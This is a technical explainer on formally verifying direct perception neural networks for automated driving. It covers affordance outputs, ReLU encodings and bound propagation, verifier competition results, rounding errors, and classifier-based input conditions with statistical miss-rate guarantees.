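# Formal Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks for Automated Driving

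## Direct perception networks and what a proof about one states

A direct perception network is a neural network that maps a camera image directly to a few quantities a driving controller can use, such as the distance to the car ahead or the next waypoint (a point the vehicle should steer towards). Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system cannot do a particular thing. For a direct perception network, the aim is to prove that no image of a described kind leads to a dangerous output. For example, a proof might show that no picture of a road bending sharply right can make the network output a hard left. Such proofs are difficult because the networks are very large and because nobody knows how to write "the road bends right" as a formula over pixels.

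### Three ways from a camera image to a steering command

The conventional design in the industry is mediated perception, also called the modular approach. Separate software modules detect lanes, cars, signs and pedestrians, merge the detections into a model of the surroundings, and then plan a path. According to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020), a large advantage of this design is that engineers can trace a bad decision to the module that caused it. However, the design loses information between perception and planning. If the perception module has no category for a ball rolling into the road, the planning module cannot slow the car for the child who may run after it.

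The opposite design, called behaviour reflex or end-to-end driving, maps pixels straight to a steering angle. It goes back to ALVINN, a small network from the late 1980s that steered a car along public roads. In *DeepDriving*, Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015) objected that human drivers supply contradictory examples. Behind a slow car, one driver waits, another passes on the left and a third passes on the right, so the training data pair nearly identical images with conflicting steering angles. They also thought a single steering angle was too weak a signal to teach a network which parts of an image matter.

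In direct perception, their middle way, the network estimates a few quantities, and a simple hand-written controller turns them into steering and braking. These quantities are called affordances, a term from the psychologist James Gibson's account of what a scene offers to someone acting in it. Affordances are useful for verification because each has a unit and a plain meaning, so a person can write down which values would be dangerous.

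### The original system: 13 affordances from a driving game

Chen and colleagues trained their network on a racing game, TORCS, because the game engine could supply the true value of every affordance with each screenshot. A person drove for 12 hours on seven tracks among computer-controlled traffic, sometimes leaving the road or hitting other cars on purpose so the data would include extreme situations. This produced 484,815 images of 280 by 210 pixels. The network used AlexNet, then a standard image-recognition design, and output 13 numbers.

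The first number is the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the road. The next seven apply while the car drives within a lane: four are the distances to the two markings of its own lane and the far edges of the lanes on either side, and three are the distances to the next car ahead in each of the three lanes. The last five apply while the car straddles a marking during a lane change, and are the distances to three markings and to the cars ahead on the left and right.

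The controller fits in a few lines of code. Its steering command was

C × (angle − dist_center / road_width)

where dist_center is the car's distance from the centre line of the lane it should be in, and C is a coefficient that varies with driving conditions. For a lane change, the controller swapped in the centre line of the target lane. Behind a slower car it moved to the left lane if that was free, otherwise to the right lane, and otherwise slowed down, with a speed computed from the estimated gap. It repeated all this ten times a second, at a normal speed of 72 km/h.

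In the game the car drove without a collision. On test tracks that the network had not trained on, the average error was 0.033 radians (about two degrees) for the angle and 16 to 19 centimetres for the markings around the car's lane. Errors in the distances to other cars were much larger, averaging roughly 5 to 8 metres in the same lane system, and Chen and colleagues considered these estimates reliable only up to about 30 metres. Scattered errors did little harm because the controller kept correcting the car's position. A pixels-to-steering network that they trained in traffic for comparison collided often, but it had only about a sixth as many training images, so the comparison probably favours direct perception. On real photographs from KITTI, a dataset recorded in European cities, a second network located nearby cars with an average error of 6.30 metres, about the same as a conventional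 car detector's 6.27.

These 13 numbers suit marked multi-lane roads and little else. In *Affordance Learning In Direct Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Vianney and Cao (2019) note that TORCS has no intersections, pedestrians or traffic lights. They trained a network to predict seven other road attributes, including the number of lanes and the distance to the next intersection, from Google Street View images with labels computed from OpenStreetMap. They point out that people must choose the affordances in advance. That choice limits what anyone can prove about the network. A proof can only rule out values of outputs that the network has, so no proof about the TORCS network could rule out a badly overestimated distance to a pedestrian.

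### Affordances in the driving systems of 2025 and 2026

Recent systems tend to output a path instead of a list of distances. NVIDIA's PilotNet, an early example, first output a steering angle. According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), it switched to a trajectory in the car's own coordinates, which an independent controller follows, because a steering angle does not determine the path a real car will take. NVIDIA's later *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) predicts 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature at intervals of a tenth of a second, and a simple motion model converts them into waypoints and headings. The research model in *Mind the Privileged-to-Camera Gap* (2026) takes images from several cameras, the vehicle's own state and a route command, and outputs six future waypoints.

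openpilot, the driver-assistance software that the company comma.ai ships to customers, still computes affordances of the older kind but makes less and less use of them. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe a first network that predicts lane lines, road edges, the car ahead and the vehicle's future path. A small second network takes the first one's features over the last two seconds and adds the desired curvature and acceleration. The lane lines and road edges serve only for visualisation. Earlier versions predicted the path a human would take and left it to a separate optimising controller to get the car there. With *openpilot 0.10* (2025), comma.ai removed that controller from steering entirely and from speed control in the experimental mode, while the standard mode kept a classical rule that depends on the predicted car ahead. In *openpilot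 0.11* (2026) the estimate of the car ahead remains as a fallback.

The meaning of "affordance" has also changed. In *AffordDrive3D* (2026), affordances are maps of drivable and collision-critical regions, which help train the network. Only the branch that outputs the trajectory has to run in the vehicle.

The learned network's role in the vehicle has also changed. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) had in mind a direct perception network as a backup for a modular system, and they tested their method on a waypoint network from Audi. In 2026, NVIDIA announced an end-to-end network to handle the core driving in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, with a classical safety system running in parallel.

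A proof can still cover the outputs of current networks, because waypoints, headings and curvatures have units and a fixed geometric meaning, just as a distance to a lane marking does. The inputs have changed more. When a network takes several seconds of images together with speed or a route command, a statement about every image has to cover every combination of these inputs instead, which is a far larger set.

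### The network as a chain of layers

Mathematically, the network is a function f from images to affordances, composed of L layers:

f(x) = g_L( … g_2(g_1(x)) … )

Here x is the list of pixel values, and each layer g_l turns one list of numbers into another. The output of layer l is f_l(x), so f_L(x) is the final output. Most layers compute weighted sums and then apply the ReLU, the function max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network made only of weighted sums and ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the output is a linear function of the input within each region.

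The early layers extract features such as edges and lane markings, and the late layers compute the affordances from them. The network has no marked boundary between the two, so the analyst picks a cut layer. The values of that layer's neurons for one image form the feature vector. In the TORCS network, the last four layers output 4,096, 4,096, 256 and 13 numbers. A cut at the 256-neuron layer would leave a late part with 256 inputs, while the whole network takes 58,800 pixels.

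This only helps if the feature vector still encodes the geometry of the road. Chen and colleagues offer some informal evidence that it does. For each neuron in the first of those four layers, they averaged the 100 images that activated it most. The averages they show correlate strongly with the car's heading, the position of lane markings and other traffic.

### The form of a property

A property consists of a condition φ on the image and an output ψ that must never occur when the condition holds. The standard example comes from Cheng and colleagues: if the road bends strongly right, the network must never suggest steering far left. Suppose the network outputs the sideways position w of the next waypoint in metres and the heading h in degrees, both counted positive to the left. Then "far left" might mean

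w ≥ 2 and h ≥ 10

with thresholds that an engineer would have to justify for the vehicle in question. Each line of ψ is a linear inequality, meaning that it compares a weighted sum of the outputs with a constant, and ψ occurs when all the inequalities hold at once. The network has the property if there is no image x for which both φ(x) and ψ(f(x)) are true.

An engineer can work around the restriction to linear inequalities when the forbidden outputs are a list of alternatives. For "far left, or off the road to the right", the engineer can write two properties and prove each one. The condition φ is harder to specify because it has no formula. Cheng and colleagues assume only that a person can tell from an image whether it holds.

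A property can be true and still guarantee very little. A network that output "straight ahead" for every image would satisfy the example property, but a car following it would leave the road at a sharp bend. A property that also forbids "straight ahead" on right-hand bends is stronger but harder to prove.

### A proof over a set and a test on a sample

A test runs the network only on chosen images, and one test set for the TORCS network had 8,639. Even with a single brightness value per pixel, on the usual scale of 256 levels, the number of possible images at the network's input size has more than 140,000 digits. A network with an average error of two degrees on the test set can still make a gross error on an image that nobody tried. Tampuu and colleagues cite a case in which a change of light alone made NVIDIA's DAVE-2 steering network fail. They also report that it would take millions of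 hours of driving to show that a fleet of reasonable size rarely causes accidents.

A proof covers every image that meets the condition, including images no camera has recorded. But it concerns only one written property of one component, whereas a drive on a real road tests the controller, the brakes and everything else together.

A proof also doesn't need to cover every possible image. Cheng and colleagues report that a verifier allowed to set each pixel freely always finds violations that experts reject, such as images without any texture. The relevant images are those from the operational design domain (ODD), which comprises the roads, weather, light and traffic for which the makers intend the system. For the TORCS car, the ODD could be marked roads with one to three lanes, speeds below 80 km/h and traffic slower than the car itself, which would exclude a snowy junction.

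A small example shows what it means for a verification method to be sound or complete. Take a late part with a single feature z between 0 and 1 and a single output y = ReLU(z) − z, read y as steering to the left, and forbid y ≥ 0.5. ReLU(z) equals z on this range, so y is always 0 and the property is true. A quick method that tracks only ranges would find that ReLU(z) lies between 0 and 1 and −z between −1 and 0, and so that y lies between −1 and 1. That range includes forbidden values, so the method returns "unknown". The method is still sound because its computed range always contains the true values, so it never reports a false property as proved. It is not complete, because a complete method, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a real violation. Here, a complete method could prove the property by treating the two straight pieces of the ReLU separately.

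If z instead ranges from −1 to 1, the output at z = −0.8 is 0.8, which is forbidden. This value of z is a counterexample, an input that meets the condition and produces the forbidden output. The function is the same in both cases, and the verdict changed only because the set of allowed values of z changed. In a driving network, a bad feature vector at the cut layer is a fault of the whole network only if some image produces it.

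### The steps of a verification

An engineer who wants such a proof for a driving network has to do the following, roughly in this order:

1. Judge whether an existing verifier can analyse the whole network, given its size and its types of layer.
2. Describe the images that the property is about, by training a small additional network to recognise the condition from the feature vector.
3. Prove, on the layers after the cut, that no feature vector in an allowed region both meets the condition and leads to the forbidden output.
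4. Check during driving that the feature vectors stay in that region, if the region comes from training data, and report the proof together with this assumption as safety evidence.
5. Extend the verification to fog, darkness and low sun.
6. Connect the network's output to the vehicle's motion, because each steering command changes the next image.
7. Train the network in a way that makes proofs easier, and repeat the proof whenever the network changes.

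## Judging whether the whole network can be analysed

A proof about the whole network, from the pixels to the waypoint, would be better than a proof about its last layers, because it would need no assumption about which feature vectors can occur. So the engineer should first find out whether a verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, can analyse the whole network. This depends less on the network's size than on how many of its ReLUs could be either active or inactive on the images in question. Verifiers have proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters and have failed on networks with about 70,000. Size is still a concern, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, small for a car camera, has 150,528 input values, and Cheng and colleagues note that the neurons of a direct perception network can number in the millions.

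### The exact encoding of a ReLU

Weighted sums are linear already, so only the ReLUs need special treatment. Take one ReLU with input z and output y = max(0, z), and suppose that z lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every allowed image. If l is at least 0, the output always equals z. If u is at most 0, the output is always 0. Either way the ReLU is decided and behaves like a linear function. If l is negative and u positive, the ReLU is undecided, and the encoding needs an extra variable a that can only be 0 or 1:

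y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u · a

y ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

Setting a = 1 turns the last line into y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z. Setting a = 0 turns the third line into y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 gives y = 0. The four lines therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

These constraints, written for every undecided ReLU and combined with constraints for the allowed inputs and the forbidden output, form a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the property is true. Solvers begin by letting each binary variable a take any value between 0 and 1. This first result is more accurate when the bounds l and u are tight, so even the exact method depends on good bounds.

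Once every a has a value, only a linear program remains, which solvers handle quickly. But k undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2^k combinations of values, which is about a million for 20 ReLUs and more than 10^90 for 300.

No known method avoids this growth in the worst case. In their 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has a property is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is therefore quick to check, but a fast general method for finding one would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three variables. A network can encode such a list, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For example, the clause "p or q or not r" fails only when p = 0, q = 0 and r = 1,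 and ReLU(r − p − q) equals 1 in that case and 0 in all others. Further ReLUs can detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1.

VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verifiers, uses 100 problems of this kind, with up to 100 variables, to check that verifiers give correct answers. Four verifiers solved all 100, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). NP-completeness limits what anyone can promise for every network, but it does not show that a particular network cannot be analysed.

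### Interval bounds and linear bounds on four neurons

Bound propagation avoids the cases altogether. It computes, layer by layer, ranges that the values cannot leave. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to work by hand:

n1 = ReLU(x1 − 2x2)

n2 = ReLU(−2x1 + x2)

n3 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

n4 = ReLU(2n1 + 2n2 − n3)

Both inputs range from −1 to 1.1. The simplest kind of bound propagation stores an interval for each neuron. The sum x1 − 2x2 is largest at x1 = 1.1 and x2 = −1, where it equals 3.1, so n1 lies between 0 and 3.1. By the same reasoning n2 lies between 0 and 3.1, and n3 between 0 and 2.1. For the upper bound on n4, the method takes the largest n1, the largest n2 and the smallest n3:

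2 × 3.1 + 2 × 3.1 − 0 = 12.4

The true maximum is 6.2, which n4 reaches at x1 = −1 and x2 = 1.1. The interval bound is twice as large because n1 and n2 peak at opposite corners of the input square. When either neuron equals 3.1, the other equals 0. An interval records how large each neuron can get but not for which input, so the method adds two peaks that never occur together. If safety required n4 to stay below 12, the interval method could not prove that it does, even though it does.

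This gets worse in deeper networks. Suppose the next layer contains the neuron ReLU(n4 − 7). Since n4 never exceeds 6.2, this neuron always outputs 0. The interval method puts its input between −7 and 5.4, so it counts a decided ReLU as undecided and passes on the range 0 to 5.4 instead of the single value 0. At each further layer, the method starts from ranges that are already too wide, multiplies the excess by the layer's weights, and again combines maximum values that cannot occur together.

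The CROWN family of methods, named after an algorithm from 2018, keeps track of the inputs. Instead of two numbers, it stores two linear functions for each neuron, one that always lies above the neuron's value and one that always lies below it. For an undecided ReLU, the upper function is the straight line that joins the two ends of the curve, and the lower one is a line through the origin:

α · z ≤ y ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l), with α between 0 and 1

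In the example, the inputs of n1 and n2 both range from −3.2 to 3.1, which gives

n1 ≤ 0.492 · (x1 − 2x2 + 3.2)

n2 ≤ 0.492 · (−2x1 + x2 + 3.2)

With α = 0 for n3, so that n3 is at least 0, the sum inside n4 is at most

0.984 · (6.4 − x1 − x2)

This is largest at x1 = x2 = −1, where it equals about 8.27. The bound has fallen from 12.4 because the terms in x1 and x2 partly cancel when the method adds the two functions. It is now low enough to prove that n4 stays below 12. The remaining excess comes from the straight upper lines. At x1 = x2 = −1, n1 is actually 1, but its upper line gives 2.07.

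Any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. The variant α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the tightest bound. This helps a good deal in deep networks, but in this example no other slope for n3 would improve on 8.27.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose to settle a property, the verifier can divide the problem and bound each part separately. In the example, it might first split on n1. If x1 − 2x2 is negative, n1 is 0 and even the interval method gives n4 ≤ 2 × 3.1 = 6.2. If it is positive, the verifier splits again, on n2. If n2 is 0, the bound is again 6.2. If n1 and n2 are both active, their ReLUs disappear from the sum, which becomes −2x1 − 2x2 − n3 and cannot exceed 4. The verifier therefore proves the exact maximum of 6.2 with three parts and no split on n3, although the three neurons of the first layer allow up to eight combinations.

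Skipping cases in this way gives good verifiers much of their speed. They split only where the bounds are too loose, and drop a part as soon as its bound is safe. They can also split the input ranges instead of the neurons. Cutting the range of x1 at 0 and running the interval method on each half lowers the bound from 12.4 to 10.2. Input splitting works well when only a few inputs vary, but an image with thousands of varying pixels has far too many inputs to split.

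The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and uses a MILP solver for some smaller networks. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) keeps β-CROWN's branch and bound but replaces the bound computation. On some of its test networks, the new method without branch and bound outperforms older verifiers that use it.

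Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, bound the network's worst-case output from both sides. A relaxation of the network gives a limit that the worst case cannot exceed, and a search over exact runs of the network finds the worst output it can confirm. The program can stop when the gap between the two is small enough. They report large speed-ups over MILP-based verification, but only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which are datasets of very small images, and they still describe the field as facing a trade-off between scalability and completeness.

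### What makes a network hard to verify

The number of undecided ReLUs has the most direct effect on whether a network can be analysed. The competition's Relusplitter benchmark isolates this effect with a program that rewrites a network to have more undecided ReLUs while computing exactly the same function. The two leading verifiers still solved all 120 problems, which include both original and rewritten networks, while a deliberately simple verifier without branch and bound solved 43%. Wider networks also tend to have more undecided ReLUs. In another benchmark, which allowed 1,000 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.6% of the properties for one image classifier and 14.3% for a wider version.

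Depth matters separately from the neuron count. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) built small steering networks specifically for verification. They found that adding depth without adding neurons widened the proved bounds by a factor of 2.3 to 3.7, so they advise making a network wider rather than deeper when it needs more capacity. This agrees with the four-neuron example and with Cheng and Yan's remark that bounding methods can lose precision after only two nonlinear layers.

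Whether the whole network can be analysed often depends on the width of the input set, meaning how many inputs vary and how far. One group of benchmark networks has up to 68 million parameters but only five varying inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of its 21 properties. If the input set shrinks to a single image, every ReLU is decided (known to be active or inactive), and the "proof" is an ordinary run of the network. A larger set leaves more ReLUs undecided, and CROWN's linear bounds fit the activation functions less closely.

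The type of layer also matters. A convolution multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, so it is linear and linear bounds pass through it without loss. Attention, the central operation of transformer networks, multiplies quantities that both depend on the image, and bounding them separately can give too wide a range. For example, if p and q are always equal and lie between −1 and 1, their product lies between 0 and 1, but separate intervals for p and q give −1 to 1.

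Transformers usually also contain layer normalisation, which divides by a standard deviation computed from the current input. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) notes that verifiers bound this division loosely, and uses batch normalisation instead, which after training only multiplies its input by a constant and adds another.

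### What verifiers could handle in 2026

VNN-COMP gives the broadest comparison, because the organisers run every verifier themselves on computers of equal cost. The event is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 8 teams and 16 regular benchmarks, while the 2026 report lists 13 programs and 24 regular benchmarks. The table gives the results that Ladner and colleagues report for α,β-CROWN on the benchmarks most relevant to driving.

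| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition under camera motion | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers (convolutional) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
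| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition (binarised) | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each, show how much verification methods have improved. When researchers first verified them, a single property took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 properties with a limit of 116 seconds per property.

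The result for VGG-16 is the most encouraging one for anyone with a large camera network. Counted from its published design, VGG-16 has about 13.5 million ReLUs, which is in the range that Cheng and colleagues describe for direct perception. But each of the 18 properties concerns small changes to a single photograph, in some cases to one pixel, and nearly every ReLU is either always active or always inactive across such a small range of inputs.

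The indoor benchmark covers physical camera motion, but only movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. A property that must hold for every picture of a right-hand bend covers a far larger set of images than either benchmark.

α,β-CROWN did much worse on the vision transformers, relative to their size. It left 77 of 200 properties undecided, even though the networks' makers had already simplified them to two or three layers and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. It left only 40 of 200 undecided for the CIFAR-100 classifiers, which are convolutional networks more than thirty times larger. The comparison is reasonable because both benchmarks exclude properties that basic linear bounds can prove, and both allow 100 seconds.

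A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties. That figure deserves caution because the benchmark's makers had removed most of the properties with known counterexamples, and those that remained would hardly expose a verifier that wrongly reports proofs. ACT also received penalties for wrong answers on two other benchmarks.

No verifier proved any of the 45 traffic-sign properties. This reflects weaknesses in the networks as much as limits of the verifiers, since α,β-CROWN found real violations for 36 of the properties. Most of the networks' weights are restricted to two values, +1 and −1, which saves memory and energy in a car, but small changes to the image easily cause the networks to misclassify signs.

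The steering networks in published work are much smaller than VGG-16. Ghalan and colleagues trained a teacher network of about 107,000 ReLUs, modelled on NVIDIA's PilotNet, but verified only its student networks, which had 5,152 to 101,888 ReLUs. Even the teacher has far fewer than the millions of neurons that Cheng and colleagues mention.

### Merging similar neurons

If a network is too large to verify, one might try to verify a smaller network that behaves almost the same. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) runs the network on a sample of inputs and records each neuron's values. A clustering algorithm then groups neurons in the same layer whose values are similar. The method keeps one neuron from each group, gives it the sum of the group's outgoing weights and deletes the rest.

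This introduces an error that grows from layer to layer. If err is the error in one layer's values, W the weights leading to the next layer, and ε the distance between the next layer's neurons and their representatives, then the next layer's error is at most |W · err| + ε. With this method, an existing verifier could in some cases handle a network on which it had previously run out of time, and in others the time fell from thousands of seconds to hundreds.

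This bound covers the sampled inputs, and Ashok and colleagues extend it only to small changes around them. The four-neuron network shows what can go wrong for other inputs. If every sampled input has x1 = x2, then n1 and n2 agree on the whole sample, and the method would merge them into one neuron with outgoing weight 4. At x1 = −1 and x2 = 1.1, the merged network outputs 0 while the original outputs 6.2. A verifier could then correctly prove that the merged network's output stays below 5 for all positive x2, even though this is false for the original.

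The method also applies only to fully connected layers, whereas camera networks begin with convolutions. It still helps explain why a smaller substitute must come with an error bound that holds over the whole input set.

### Rounding errors and wrong verdicts

The mathematics above uses exact real numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting 100 million from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. A network adds thousands of terms per neuron, and the verifier, the training software and the car's processor may add them in different orders. The waypoint computed in the car can therefore reach 2 metres despite a proof that it stays below 2 metres, if its maximum in exact arithmetic is 1.9999999.

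The competition changed its rules to deal with this. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one verifier could then prove a property while another refuted it, and the organisers would have to count both answers as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must meet the input conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed reference software. If the output reaches the forbidden region only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result does not count against a verifier that claimed a proof. The organisers concede that under any such rule, the verdict in borderline cases still depends on the software.

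A few verifiers round outwards so that their ranges always contain the exact values. PyRAT's developers claim this guarantee for calculations on an ordinary processor, but not on the graphics processors that make large networks feasible. A simpler precaution is to prove a slightly stronger property, for example that the waypoint stays below 1.95 metres when the limit is 2. The margin has to exceed the combined rounding errors of the verifier and the car. If the car runs a compressed version of the network with less precise weights, the engineer should verify that version, because it is a different function.

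Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. In the regular part of the competition, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 results that the organisers counted as incorrect, and α,β-CROWN had one. Some of these were missing or invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. An engineer can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but cannot check a bare "proved" that way. The organisers' long-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, it makes sense to run a second, independently written verifier on any property that matters for safety.

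### Checks before attempting a whole-network proof

An engineer can recognise most hopeless cases before spending much computing time:

1. Write down the input set. A verifier needs constraints on the pixels, or on a few quantities from which a formula produces the pixels. If nobody can supply them, the analysis cannot start, however small the network is.
2. Compare the network's layers with those that the verifier supports and bounds well. Layer normalisation and attention are warning signs. Replacing a layer means retraining, and the proof then holds only for the new network.
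3. Search for a counterexample, then compute linear bounds once without splitting. The simple verifier SuperSimple does just this. It proved 544 properties in the regular benchmarks, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, so a failure here is not final.
4. Compare the bounds with the outputs on sampled images. If the waypoint moves by 30 centimetres across the samples and the bounds allow 40 metres, the bounds are probably far too loose. Counting the undecided ReLUs in each layer shows where this begins. If nearly all are undecided from an early layer onwards, branch and bound has little chance.
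5. Halve the input set and compute the bounds again. If they shrink markedly and only one or two quantities vary, splitting will probably succeed, since ten halvings of one quantity make 1,024 parts. Halving each of 150,528 pixel values just once would make 2^150,528.

When the bounds are too loose, the engineer can narrow the input set or train a smaller network for the same task. Some verifiers, including NNV, also offer a statistical method that scales better to large networks but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

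None of this helps with the property about right-hand bends, which already fails the first check. For such properties, the remaining option is to analyse only the layers after the cut.

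## Describing the images a property is about

Cutting the network makes the verification problem much smaller, but the verifier still needs the condition φ in a form it can calculate with. Cheng and colleagues therefore train a small extra network to imitate a person's judgement of whether an image satisfies φ, for example whether the road bends sharply right, so the proof can be no more reliable than that network.

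### Why pixel constraints cannot describe a right-hand bend

A constraint on pixels refers to brightness values at fixed positions in the image. Images of a right-hand bend are hard to describe this way because the bend can begin near the car or far away, its markings can be white, yellow or worn off, and a lorry can hide half of it. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) make the same point about stop signs in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. A formula for "a stop sign is in view" would have to cover every position, shape, angle and colour a stop sign can have. Anyone who had such a formula could program the detector directly, without machine learning.

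A further problem with linear inequalities, which verifiers handle best, is that if two images satisfy a list of them, so does every blend of the two. A list that admits photographs of two right-hand bends, one taken at noon and one at night, therefore also admits their half-and-half blend, which is a double exposure with two roads in it.

Without a condition, the verifier can set every pixel to any value between 0 and 1, and it finds the textureless counterexamples that Cheng and colleagues' experts rejected. Xie and colleagues saw the same with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They checked whether a network was always confident when it recognised a given digit. The counterexamples were often random noise, and none looked much like a real digit. Such a counterexample refutes the property for the network as a mathematical function, but an engineer can't tell from it whether the network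 also fails on an image that a camera could produce.

### Small balls around a single image

The usual way around this is to start from one real image x and allow each pixel to change by at most a small amount ε:

x_i − ε ≤ x'_i ≤ x_i + ε for every pixel i

The set of all images x' that satisfy this is a pixel-wise ball with radius ε. Two inequalities per pixel define it. They don't need to describe the road, because a person has already judged the image at the centre, and a tiny change to the pixels cannot make a bending road in that image straight.

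Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, measured how much of a dataset such balls cover. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel. Any two MNIST images of the same digit were considerably further apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verifier competition, and verified balls around the training images contained none of the test images. Larger balls don't solve the problem. For one training image of a 1, the network misclassified an image within 0.2 of it as an 8. A test image of a 1 that had this as its closest training image was further away than the misclassified image.

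Road images have the same difficulty. When the car moves forward a little, the edge of a lane marking shifts by a pixel, and that pixel changes from dark asphalt to white paint, which puts the next camera image far outside a ball of radius 0.05 around the previous one. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) calls such specifications "extremely overfitted". Pixel-wise balls describe slight sensor noise reasonably well, but even a million of them would cover very few of the images a car takes on right-hand bends.

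### A classifier that reads the feature vector

Cheng and colleagues replace the missing formula with a trained network, the input classifier h. The procedure has four steps:

1. People label each image with 1 if the road bends strongly right, and with 0 otherwise.
2. The engineer runs every labelled image through the driving network up to the cut layer l and stores the feature vector f_l(x).
3. The engineer trains h to predict the label from the feature vector.
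4. The verifier searches for a feature vector z for which h outputs 1 and the remaining layers produce the forbidden output:

h(z) = 1 and ψ(g_L( … g_{l+1}(z) … ))

If h consists of weighted sums and ReLUs, a verifier can encode it the same way it encodes the driving network. Suppose h computes a score s(z) and outputs 1 when the score is at least 0. The condition "the road bends strongly right" then becomes the inequality s(z) ≥ 0, and the verification problem has no pixel variables.

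The method rests on two assumptions. Perfect training means that h gives the correct label for every training image. An engineer can check this, although a classifier with enough neurons can also achieve it by memorising the images. Perfect generalisation means that h is correct for every possible image:

h(f_l(x)) = 1 exactly when φ(x) is true

Nobody can check this. "Every possible image" even includes noise, for which a person might have no answer.

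A valid proof needs only half of this assumption, namely that h outputs 1 for every right-hand bend. If h also outputs 1 for some other roads, the property is harder to prove, but this never leads to a false proof. For example, if h outputs 1 for some left-hand bends, the driving network will correctly steer far left on them, and the verifier will report this as a counterexample even though the error is the classifier's.

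### The four cases and the "1 − γ" guarantee

Cheng and colleagues then drop both assumptions and consider a randomly drawn image. It falls into one of four cases with these probabilities:

| | Image meets the condition | Image does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| h outputs 1 | α | β |
| h outputs 0 | γ | 1 − α − β − γ |

The proof covers the images in the upper row, and the property doesn't apply to those in the lower right. The remaining images, which meet the condition but which h misses, occur with probability γ. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the proof gives a statistical guarantee with probability 1 − γ. They also require that the network not produce the forbidden output on any training image that h misses, which the engineer can check by running the network.

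The guarantee is correct as a statement about all images, but it can mislead. Suppose h correctly recognises 18% of all images as right-hand bends and misses another 2%. Then γ is 2% and the guarantee is 98%. But right-hand bends make up only 20% of the images, so the share of them that h misses is

γ / (α + γ) = 0.02 / 0.20 = 10%

The proof does not cover one in ten right-hand bends. The rarer the condition, the more 1 − γ overstates the proof's coverage. If only 1% of images show a sharp right-hand bend, a classifier that always outputs 0 has a guarantee of 99%, even though the proof covers no images. The miss rate, γ / (α + γ), is therefore the better number to report.

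### Estimating the miss rate

Cheng and colleagues don't explain how to estimate γ. The training images can't be used because h has learned their labels, so the engineer needs new images, drawn at random from the operational design domain and labelled by people who do not see the output of h. If 5,000 such images include 1,000 right-hand bends and h misses 100 of them, the estimate for γ is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 2.4%. The estimated miss rate is 10% of the bends, with an interval of roughly 8% to 12%.

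These intervals assume independent images. At ten images a second, a bend that lasts five seconds yields 50 nearly identical images, so 1,000 images from 20 bends give little more information than 20 images would. Using one image per bend is safer. Whole sequences are also worth checking separately, because a 10% miss rate could mean that h misses every bend for half a second or that it misses one bend in ten from beginning to end. The controller has a much better chance of correcting a brief error than one that lasts the whole bend.

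If h misses none of n independent bends, its miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A thousand bends without a miss would show that the rate is below about 0.3%, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 bends without a miss.

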